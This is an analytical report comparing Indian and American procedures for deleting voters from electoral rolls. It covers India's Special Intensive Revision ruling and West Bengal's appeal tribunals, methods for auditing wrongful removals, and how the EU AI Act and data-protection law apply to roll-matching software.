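Indian registration officers must ordinarily give notice before deleting a name from the electoral roll. In *Association For Democratic Reforms v. Election Commission of India*, Chief Justice Kant (2026) describes the procedure in Rule 21A of the Registration of Electors Rules, 1960. Before publishing the final roll, the officer posts a list of names that may need deleting, with the time and place of a hearing, and considers written or spoken objections. If the officer thinks a voter has moved or was never eligible, the voter must, as far as practicable, have a reasonable chance to argue against the deletion.

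The Supreme Court of India explained what a fair hearing requires in *Lal Babu Hussein v. Electoral Registration Officer* (1995), a case about voters in Delhi and Bombay whom officials suspected of being foreigners. The judges said that an officer may ask a new applicant for evidence of citizenship. If someone is already on the roll, however, officials must presume that an earlier officer followed the rules when adding the name. They can still correct mistakes, but they must tell the voter "why a suspicion has arisen" so that the voter can answer it.

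A voter who loses can appeal to the district magistrate, the senior official in the district, within 15 days, and then to the state's chief electoral officer within 30 days of the magistrate's decision. An appeal can restore a voter's name in time for an election only if it finishes by the last day for candidates' nominations, because the Representation of the People Act 1950 bars officers from adding or deleting names from then until the election ends.

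This freeze protects voters from late deletions more completely than the American quiet period, because it covers individual removals as well as removal programs. But it also prevents the correction of earlier wrongful deletions. The quiet period stops only removals, so an American office can keep restoring voters until election day.

### The ruling on the Special Intensive Revision

In Bihar, the SIR removed names for which no form was returned, which cut the roll from 78.9 million names to 72.4 million in the draft. After claims and hearings, officers deleted another 366,000 names and added 2.15 million, including some new voters, for a final roll of 74.2 million. Far more people were therefore removed because no form came back than because an officer heard their case and rejected it.

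The petitioners argued that this broke Rule 21A and the presumption in *Lal Babu Hussein*. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 27 May 2026, more than six months after Bihar had voted using the new roll. Kant accepted that a name on the roll is presumed valid, but held that this presumption is only a rule of evidence and cannot prevent the ECI from checking everyone again. He limited *Lal Babu Hussein* to disputes about particular voters, as distinct from a revision of a whole roll.

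The court held that the SIR kept the protections of Rule 21A in substance and spread them over several stages. Officers visit homes and publish a draft roll, and voters can then file claims. Anyone whose eligibility is in doubt receives a notice, a hearing and a reasoned decision. Because the draft is provisional, the judges did not regard leaving a name off it as a deletion.

The court also gave weight to safeguards it had ordered while the case was pending. It had required the ECI to publish the missing names, accept Aadhaar as proof of identity, and cooperate with legal volunteers who helped voters file claims. The process would have been harder to defend without these orders, and the court acknowledged that the original design raised legitimate concerns.

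The ruling is weakest on the people left off the draft. Kant quotes a passage from *Lal Babu Hussein* that applied the removal procedure to names officials sought to remove through a special revision, "whether intensive or otherwise". That is hard to reconcile with his statement that the earlier court had not considered an intensive revision. The court also cited the right of appeal as a reason the SIR was fair, but it offered Bihar's voters wrongly listed as absent, dead, moved or duplicated judicial review, which means going to a court instead of the district magistrate.

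The Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the ECI's Special Intensive Revision of Electoral Rolls* reports that in later phases such voters have had no appeal process and booth-level officers have told them to apply as new voters. Petitioners from Delhi asked why these voters could not use the change-of-address form instead. The form matters because a new applicant has to show eligibility from the beginning, while someone correcting an old entry can rely on that entry.

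The court allowed the ECI to make a limited inquiry into citizenship. The ECI can decline to list a person whose papers leave their citizenship in doubt, but this does not make the person a foreigner. It must refer the case to the government authority that decides citizenship, which should preferably rule before the next election. The person stays off the roll until the authority rules, so they cannot vote if the ruling is delayed past the election.

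In *Yes SIR, no voters*, a column for the legal news site Bar and Bench, Anand objects that the court judged the revision as it had judged the government's 2016 withdrawal of most of India's banknotes, when it deferred to officials on economic policy. He thinks removing voters calls for closer scrutiny. He also cites an analysis of Bihar in which Muslims were 24.7% of the people first left off the roll and 32% of those removed after checks. These were different groups, so the figures don't show that hearings increased the disparity, but the court did not ask the ECI to explain either share. Benwal (2026), in *Supreme Court Must Revisit Verdict Upholding SIR*, reports that Abhay Oka, a retired judge of the court, also wants it to reconsider its verdict.

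The court has upheld the Bihar revision, but it has not approved everything the ECI did later. In October 2026 the court asked the ECI to respond to a new challenge to the SIR (Mohanty, 2026, *SC issues notice to ECI on SIR, voter deletions*). On 28 October the judges clarified that they had not ruled on whether the logical-discrepancy category is legal and had only permitted it in West Bengal as an interim measure. Two days later they told the ECI to act against people who submit voter-objection forms in bulk, a practice much like the mass challenges in the United States.

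### West Bengal's 19 tribunals

Judges had decided West Bengal's disputed cases, so the usual appeal to a district magistrate was unsuitable. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ordered a separate appeal system, and 19 tribunals began work only weeks before the state voted in late April. The court declined removed voters' request to vote while their appeals were pending. In April it used Article 142 of the Constitution, an exceptional power to do complete justice in a case, to order that anyone whose appeal succeeded before a cut-off date be restored to the roll in time to vote.

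Very few people could benefit. By 7 August, more than three months after the vote, the tribunals had decided 82,782 of about 3.81 million appeals, or 2.2%, according to official figures reported by Bar and Bench. The share decided before the vote must have been smaller. Bar and Bench wrote that the voters the tribunals restored to the roll had been unable to vote in the election.

| Date in 2026 | Appeals decided | Appeals pending |
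|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 82,782 | 3,727,838 |
| September | about 100,000 | about 3,718,000 |

At that pace, the tribunals would need more than 15 years to finish. Four of their judges have resigned. The total may also have included many appeals that did not seek to restore a voter, because people could also appeal against someone's inclusion, as the state's chief electoral officer had done.

Accounts conflict on how many appeals came from removed voters and how many challenged inclusions. In August lawyers told the Supreme Court that 80% challenged inclusions, LiveLaw reported. The ECI gave no breakdown when it filed its figures in September. In November the court heard that removed voters had filed 2.2 million of the 3.8 million appeals, or 58%. The November figure is more plausible because judges had restored only about 3.2 million voters in all. If 80% of the 3.8 million appeals challenged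 inclusions, nearly every restoration had been appealed.

Of the cases decided by August, 75,443 ended with the voter on the roll and 7,339 with the voter off it, a success rate of 91%. Judges had already considered the same people, so the high rate suggests that many voters had been eligible but had lacked the right papers, or enough time, at the earlier hearing. The rate may not hold for the remaining appeals, because the tribunals may have taken urgent or simple cases first. But even if only half of the 2.2 million appeals from removed voters succeeded, 1.1 million eligible people would have missed the April election.

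On 23 November the Supreme Court told the tribunals to hear removed voters' appeals first and postpone appeals against inclusion, which the judges said were not urgent, Bar and Bench reported. It also ordered more tribunals and gave priority to Kolkata, where municipal elections were due on 7 December. The sequence was sensible, but the order came eight months after the tribunals were created and two weeks before Kolkata's elections.

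### The two systems compared

The differences within each country are as large as those between them, so the table separates the main procedures.

| | US, suspected move | US, citizenship flag | India, ordinary deletion | India, SIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what | The office needs the voter's written confirmation, or silence and two missed elections | The voter must show or affirm citizenship | The officer must explain the doubt and hear the voter | The voter must return a form and show a link to an old roll, or documents |
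| Time to respond | About two to four years | 14 days in Virginia in 2024, 30 in Texas | Until the hearing | About a month for the form in Bihar, then a period for claims |
| Does silence mean removal? | Only if the voter also stays away from the polls | Usually | Not automatically, but the officer may decide without the voter | Yes, from the draft roll |
| Can the voter return before the vote? | The voter can still vote during the wait | Only with quick proof, or through a provisional ballot or same-day registration | Only before nominations close | The same, and in West Bengal through a tribunal before the cut-off |

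An American citizenship check is more like India's SIR than like the American procedure for movers. Under both the check and the SIR, the voter has weeks to produce proof, and an official can treat the flag as correct if no answer comes. An Indian migrant labourer and a naturalised American who has changed address can therefore both lose their vote by not replying in time.

The two countries differ more in what happens once a voter objects. Tom Reed can vote while his county waits to learn whether he has moved. In West Bengal, people with pending appeals could not vote, although the tribunals went on to rule for the voter in nine out of ten early decisions. Letting them vote would also have admitted some ineligible people, and the rolls are frozen partly to give every candidate a settled list. But a settled list is less useful when millions of appeals against it remain undecided, and a voter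 restored in August has already missed the April election.

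## Testing, auditing and overseeing matching systems

An appeal corrects one removal, and only if the voter knows about it. To count the eligible voters a matching system removes, an election office or outside researcher also has to look for removed voters who never appealed.

### Counting wrongful removals

The most direct way to measure how often a matching system flags eligible voters is to check a random sample of flagged voters against documents, by phone or at the door. A small sample is enough to reveal a high error rate. If staff check 400 flags and find 20 eligible voters, the estimated error rate is 5%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Samples are less useful for showing that the error rate is very low. If 300 checks find no errors, the true rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 eligible voters among a million flags.

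Staff rarely settle every case. If another 40 of the 400 stay open, the error rate is 5% if all 40 people are ineligible and 15% if all are eligible, and a report should give both figures. In their audit of old California voter lists, McVeigh and colleagues repeated their analysis with every unresolved pair counted as a false match. The gap between their two programs came mainly from people who had moved, so a sample should include enough movers to measure errors among them separately.

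Researchers in Wisconsin checked which flagged people later voted at their old address. This is cheap where poll books are public, but it misses wrongly flagged people who don't vote. If 100 of 1,000 flagged voters still live at the same address and half of them vote, the researchers find 50 and report an error rate of 5% instead of 10%. Clerical mistakes can raise the measured rate. If clerks wrongly record a vote for 1% of the 900 people who really moved, nine correct flags will look like errors. The method also works only while flagged voters can still vote, as they could in Wisconsin, because an eligible voter who stays home or is turned away after being removed leaves no vote to find.

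Where both files contain a more reliable identifier, such as a Social Security number, researchers can use it to check matches that the software made without it. *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale* (2026) did this with North Carolina's voter rolls and found that 97.8% of the software's matches were to the right person. According to the study, that figure is flattering because the software was linking a register to itself and had cleaned the names the same way on both sides; records in a voter roll and a death file agree less well.

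Many of the wrong links in North Carolina matched a person to a relative or namesake at the same address. These errors changed the study's main result by only about 0.001, because that result concerned which people lived together. If an election office made the same error and linked a living son to his father's death record, it would cancel the son's registration.

An identifier check also works only when both files contain the person's number, which was true of 35% of the pairs in Iowa's 2012 Crosscheck list. It tests only whether two records belong to the same person, so it cannot reveal outdated records like those that caused many of SAVE's mistakes.

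For files without a shared identifier, *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the share of false links, and notes that missed links are much harder to count. An office can also add decoys, such as 10,000 invented voters with realistic names and birth dates, to a test copy of the roll. Every flag on a decoy is then a false match. Some names should be much more common than others, as on a real roll, because decoys with evenly spread names would miss the false matches that affect voters with common names like Maria Garcia.

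### Why few complaints prove little

A low number of complaints does not show that a cleanup removed few eligible voters, though officials often cite it as a defense. Telangana's chief electoral officer, for example, said that perhaps fewer than 5% of deleted voters had registered again. Suppose an office removes 10,000 voters, of whom 2,000 are eligible. Its letters reach 1,200 (60%) of those 2,000, and 600 (half) of the recipients open and understand them. Of these, 240 (40%) object before the deadline, and 192 (80%) of those who object have the right papers. The office restores those 192 voters, so more than 98% of its removals stand, even though 1,808 of the people still removed are eligible.

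Suppose a second office also removes 10,000 voters, but only 192 of them are eligible, and all 192 appeal and win. The two offices publish identical figures, although the first wrongly removed ten times as many voters.

The success rate among people who appeal tends to overstate how many removals were wrong, because those with strong cases and good papers are more likely to try. West Bengal's early rate of 91% may therefore be too high for the voters who are still waiting. To tell the two invented offices apart, someone would have to visit a random sample of people who never won an appeal. With 300 visits, they would find about 55 eligible voters on the first office's list and none on the second's.

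### What outsiders can inspect

The NVRA requires states to keep "all records concerning the implementation" of their list maintenance programs for at least two years and to let the public inspect them. The records must include the name and address of everyone the office sent a mover's card, and whether each person replied.

Courts disagree about whether the roll itself is one of these records. When the Public Interest Legal Foundation, J. Christian Adams's group, asked Hawaii for its statewide roll, the state told it to get the lists from each county. In April 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states sided with Hawaii, reasoning that the roll is the "object" of list maintenance and not a record of how the state carries it out. Two other appeals courts had ruled the opposite. In its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the foundation asked the Supreme Court to settle the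 conflict, arguing that a roll concerns its own maintenance just as a finished car concerns its production.

Counting wrongful removals requires copies of the roll from two dates, the reason for each removal, and the rule that produced the flags. Two copies are needed because a single one shows only the people who are still on the roll. The Hawaii ruling should keep most of this public, because the court accepted that the Act covers records describing how a state keeps its roll accurate.

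Getting the records can still be slow and expensive. According to the trial court in *Greater Birmingham Ministries v. Merrill*, Alabama refused two of the three sets of records that a civil rights group had requested. For the third it asked one cent per voter, or $1,123.10. The six states exempt from the NVRA need not follow its disclosure rules. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Public Interest Legal Foundation, Inc. v. Wolfe* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld Wisconsin's exemption in August 2026. Wisconsin had supplied its records under state law, for a fee and without birth details. ERIC's lists of suspected movers stay secret unless a court orders their release.

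In India anyone can read the roll, but the Election Commission of India publishes it as images of pages, which a computer cannot search. In 2018 the Supreme Court rejected a petition by opposition Congress politician Kamal Nath for searchable text. Congress leader Rahul Gandhi demanded machine-readable rolls again in August 2025, and Chief Election Commissioner Gyanesh Kumar replied that they would endanger voters' privacy.

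Publishing rolls as images makes bulk misuse harder but doesn't prevent it, since a party or company with money can convert a whole state's roll. It is a bigger obstacle to small groups such as Alt News, which had to digitise 1.28 million records before it could compare Muslim and Hindu voters in West Bengal. Any conversion also risks the kind of reading errors that spoiled the ECI's copy of the 2002 rolls. The lack of published rules is a more serious gap, because even with a searchable roll, an outsider could find the people who had disappeared from the roll but would not know which test they had failed.

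### Privacy against openness

According to the Election Assistance Commission, American voter files can show a person's address, party and which elections they voted in, but never whom they voted for. Most states ban commercial use of the files and let some people, such as victims of domestic abuse, hide their details. People also use open rolls to bring mass challenges. Removing birth dates to protect voters makes outsiders' matching less accurate, so challengers using redacted files will make more false matches.

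The Justice Department asked most states for their complete voter rolls, which contain more than the public can see, including birth dates, licence numbers and partial Social Security numbers. Michigan offered only its public version, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the state (Congressional Research Service, *United States v. Benson*, 2026). The law that the department relied on covers papers that "come into" an official's possession, and the judges reasoned that Michigan makes its roll itself. By November the department had lost all of its district court suits (Childers, *DOJ ends winless in voter roll crusade*, 2026).

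According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Groups Sue Alaska Division of Elections* (2026), Alaska handed over its full roll and agreed to remove voters at the department's request. A state court has let the resulting privacy lawsuit proceed (EPIC's *Trial Court Denies Alaska’s Bid to Dismiss Case*). A national copy of the rolls could help find people registered in several states, but it would also be a single target for thieves, far larger than the Crosscheck data that Florida exposed.

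Election offices can avoid much of the conflict between transparency and privacy by publishing information about the matching system instead of about individuals. A matching rule, the number of flags, and the error rate in a random sample contain no personal data. Publishing lists of flagged voters is harder to justify, because publicly calling someone a suspected felon or noncitizen can harm them. But the release of Florida's felon list in 2004 let reporters find people on it who had received clemency. Giving such lists to independent auditors bound by confidentiality would keep most of that benefit.

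### When a match alone is enough

Whatever error rate an audit finds, someone must decide whether it is low enough to remove people without further evidence. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is ineligible, W the cost of a wrongful removal, and L the cost of leaving a wrong entry in place. Removing the person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and leaving them on the roll has an expected cost of p × L. Removal is the better choice only if

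p ÷ (1 − p) > W ÷ L

If a wrongful removal is 100 times as bad as leaving a wrong entry on the roll, the odds that the person is ineligible must be better than 100 to one to justify removal, which means a probability above 99%.

Iowa's 2012 Crosscheck list makes a good test because the data include which registrations people used to vote. The Social Security digits agreed in 25,987 pairs of registrations. In 2,542 of those pairs, the person had voted only with the older registration, so cancelling it would have been a mistake. Even if the other 23,445 older registrations were all out of date, cancelling the older registration in every pair would have been wrong in about one case in ten.

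The harm from each kind of error can be measured in votes. Seven of the 23,445 outdated entries were part of an apparent double vote, so each entry left in place led to about 0.0003 unlawful votes on average. If half of the wrongly cancelled voters would have failed to register again in time, each wrongful removal loses 0.5 lawful votes. W ÷ L is then about 1,700, so odds of nine to one are far too low to justify cancelling, unless one considers a double vote at least as bad as the loss of 180 lawful votes.

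Outdated entries also waste postage. If each one costs $5, cancelling all the older registrations would save about $117,000 but stop 1,271 people from voting, a saving of $92 per lost vote. Same-day registration strengthens the case for cancelling, but not enough to justify it. Even if only 5% of wrongly cancelled voters failed to get back on the roll, W ÷ L would be about 170.

Sending a letter to the wrong person does little harm, so a much weaker match can justify one. Morse and colleagues similarly propose that federal law base a voter's protection on the quality of the evidence. They want officials to act faster on good evidence that a voter has moved, and they note that voters flagged as noncitizens have relatively little protection. A task force of 41 state and local election officials endorsed their report, including Christina Adkins of Texas and Brianna Lennon of Boone County, Missouri,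 who have both dealt with SAVE's mistakes.

### Comparing the safeguards

An office whose matches fall below the threshold has several ways to avoid removing eligible voters.

| Safeguard | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial before use | Bad rules and badly converted data | Problems absent from the test data | Delay |
| Published rules and error rates | Rules that outsiders can show to be wrong | Mistakes in one voter's record | Some help to people trying to avoid a match |
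| Second independent source | False matches and old records | Mistakes that both sources share | More sharing of personal data |
| Human review | Cases where the file or the voter contradicts the flag | Anything a hurried reviewer approves | Staff time |
| No removal by silence | Voters who never saw or understood the letter | Voters whom the office removes without a letter | Outdated entries stay longer |
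| Cut-off before elections | None directly, but it leaves time to correct them | Mistakes that nobody notices | Months without bulk removals |
| Automatic restoration | Mistakes found after removal | Mistakes that nobody finds | Some ineligible people return |

It is far better to find a matching system's problems in a simulation than after notices have gone out to voters. Germany plans to base its 2031 census on existing registers, and *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026) simulated the matching. With large registers, even the most favourable assumptions produced between 500,000 and one million missed matches. A medium rate of errors in the records left 450,630 unclear cases. At five minutes each, one person would need about 37,500 hours to review them, or more than 20 years of full-time work. The rebuilt SAVE and the ECI's family-link tests were both rushed into use.

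A simulation includes only the errors its designers thought of. A trial in one county, with staff checking every flag before anyone loses a registration, would also test the letters to voters, the deadlines and the clerks' work.

Publication costs less than any other item in the table. Publishing a rule could show someone who wants to register twice which detail to change. That is a fair reason to withhold the exact cut-off used in a fraud investigation, but a poor reason to hide how many siblings will get a voter flagged. The published error rate must be the share of flagged voters who are eligible, which the test that Florida's contractor relied on did not measure.

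The Public Interest Legal Foundation's *Best Practices for Achieving Integrity in Voter Registration* found that American jurisdictions, both large and small, often lack written schedules and guidelines for list maintenance, so many have little to publish. The foundation also recommends auditing each state's roll every four years, using commercial address data to find outdated entries. This audit would not reveal wrongful removals unless it also followed up with a sample of the people removed.

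Checking flagged names against a second source has the best record when that source is independent. After officials gained access to passport data and revised their results, St. Louis County's list of suspected noncitizens shrank by about four-fifths. Texas compared its list with licence records in only about six weeks, and could have done so before it sent the names to the counties.

Human reviewers do well when they have time and new information, as Delhi's officers did when they visited flagged voters. In West Bengal and some Indiana counties, however, reviewers did little more than sign off.

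Token human review can leave many errors in place, as it did in Michigan's unemployment system. From 2013 to 2015, the state's MiDAS software accused claimants of fraud, often without any human decision, and the state demanded heavy penalties from them. A later state review of 22,427 fully automatic findings reversed about 93%. In a separate group of cases where staff had some involvement, about 44% of the findings were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but staff involvement did not make the findings reliable.

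People also tend to trust a machine's answer, particularly if disagreeing with it could get them into trouble. An office can measure this by mixing files of voters it knows are eligible into the reviewers' pile and counting how many the reviewers clear. If they clear hardly any, the office should not count the review as a safeguard.

Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015 to 2019) compared the income that welfare recipients reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If a recipient did not explain a difference, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and billed them for the apparent overpayment. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and properly claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The government later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither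 fair nor legal".

The scheme worked roughly like a 30-day citizenship letter. The agency had weak evidence, left the other person to disprove it, and treated no reply as agreement. The NVRA's long wait for suspected movers avoids this but keeps some outdated entries for up to four years. That drawback is quite small when inactive voters can still vote.

It is hard to measure how many voters a pre-election cut-off for removals protects, because a removal that never happened leaves no record. A cut-off protects voters better if it still lets officials restore people to the roll, as the American quiet period does and India's freeze does not.

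**Restoration.** When an office learns that a rule or data source was faulty, it already has the names of everyone affected. Texas used its list of names in August 2026, when it told counties to reinstate citizens whom SAVE had wrongly flagged. Florida left restoration to its counties after the 2000 purge, and years later some had still not replied to the state. Restoring everyone also brings back some ineligible people, so it suits cases in which the office knows the rule was bad. If the office doubts only a few flags, it can check those voters individually.

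### Whether the EU's AI Act covers roll cleaning

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act applies its main requirements, such as risk assessment before sale, to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems meant to influence an election or how people vote. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system's classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, regardless of its actual effect. Voting behaviour includes whether people vote at all, so software sold to keep certain voters away from the polls could qualify as high-risk. Software sold to remove dead voters from the rolls would not qualify, even if it also removed thousands of living voters.

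The Commission puts automatic ballot counting outside the high-risk category, and its online guide, *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, does not mention roll cleaning. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy asks the Commission to state that systems for maintaining voter eligibility lists are out of scope, though it concedes that their errors could affect participation. That is probably the correct reading of the Act, but the result is odd because the Act classes AI that decides who is eligible for essential public benefits as high-risk.

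Many matching programs may not count as AI under the Act. In a footnote about websites that suggest a party to vote for, the Commission says that purely rule-based or statistical matching, without adaptive or inferential features, is not an AI system. By the same reasoning, Crosscheck's identical-name rule and the ECI's age tests would fall outside the Act, but a language model that compares names would be covered. Programs such as fastLink, which estimate their weights from the data, are harder to classify.

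The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*) moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission expects to finish its classification guidelines by the end of 2026.

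The EU's older data protection law fits roll cleaning better. It gives people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with legal effects, such as cancelling a voter's registration. Exceptions include decisions authorised by a law that also protects the person. The rule does not apply if an official properly considers each case, but it should still apply if the official signs every notice without reading it.

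### What American and Indian law lack

Neither American nor Indian law limits how often a matching system may be wrong. The Help America Vote Act requires states to ensure that they do not remove eligible voters in error, but it does not require them to count such errors. The National Voter Registration Act does not define what counts as evidence that a voter is not a citizen. American law protects recipients of federal benefits more clearly than it protects voters, since an agency must independently verify a computer match and notify the person before it stops a payment.

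Judges have stopped some federal list-matching for other reasons. One struck down the administration's plan to check state rolls against immigration databases and press states to remove voters (CBS News, *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls*, 2026). Another ordered the administration to stop making and distributing lists of supposed noncitizens, finding that it had probably broken privacy and rulemaking laws (Knutson, *In victory for voters, judge orders Trump administration to stop challenging votes*, 2026). But an agency could give proper notice, follow the rulemaking steps and still produce a list that wrongly includes many citizens.

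India's election rules require a hearing before an ordinary deletion, but they don't require the ECI to test its software, publish its rules or report its errors. India's 2023 data protection law requires accurate data for decisions about people but doesn't give them a right to human review of automated decisions. The Right to Information Act should help outsiders, but they did not obtain the ECI's definition of a logical discrepancy through it.
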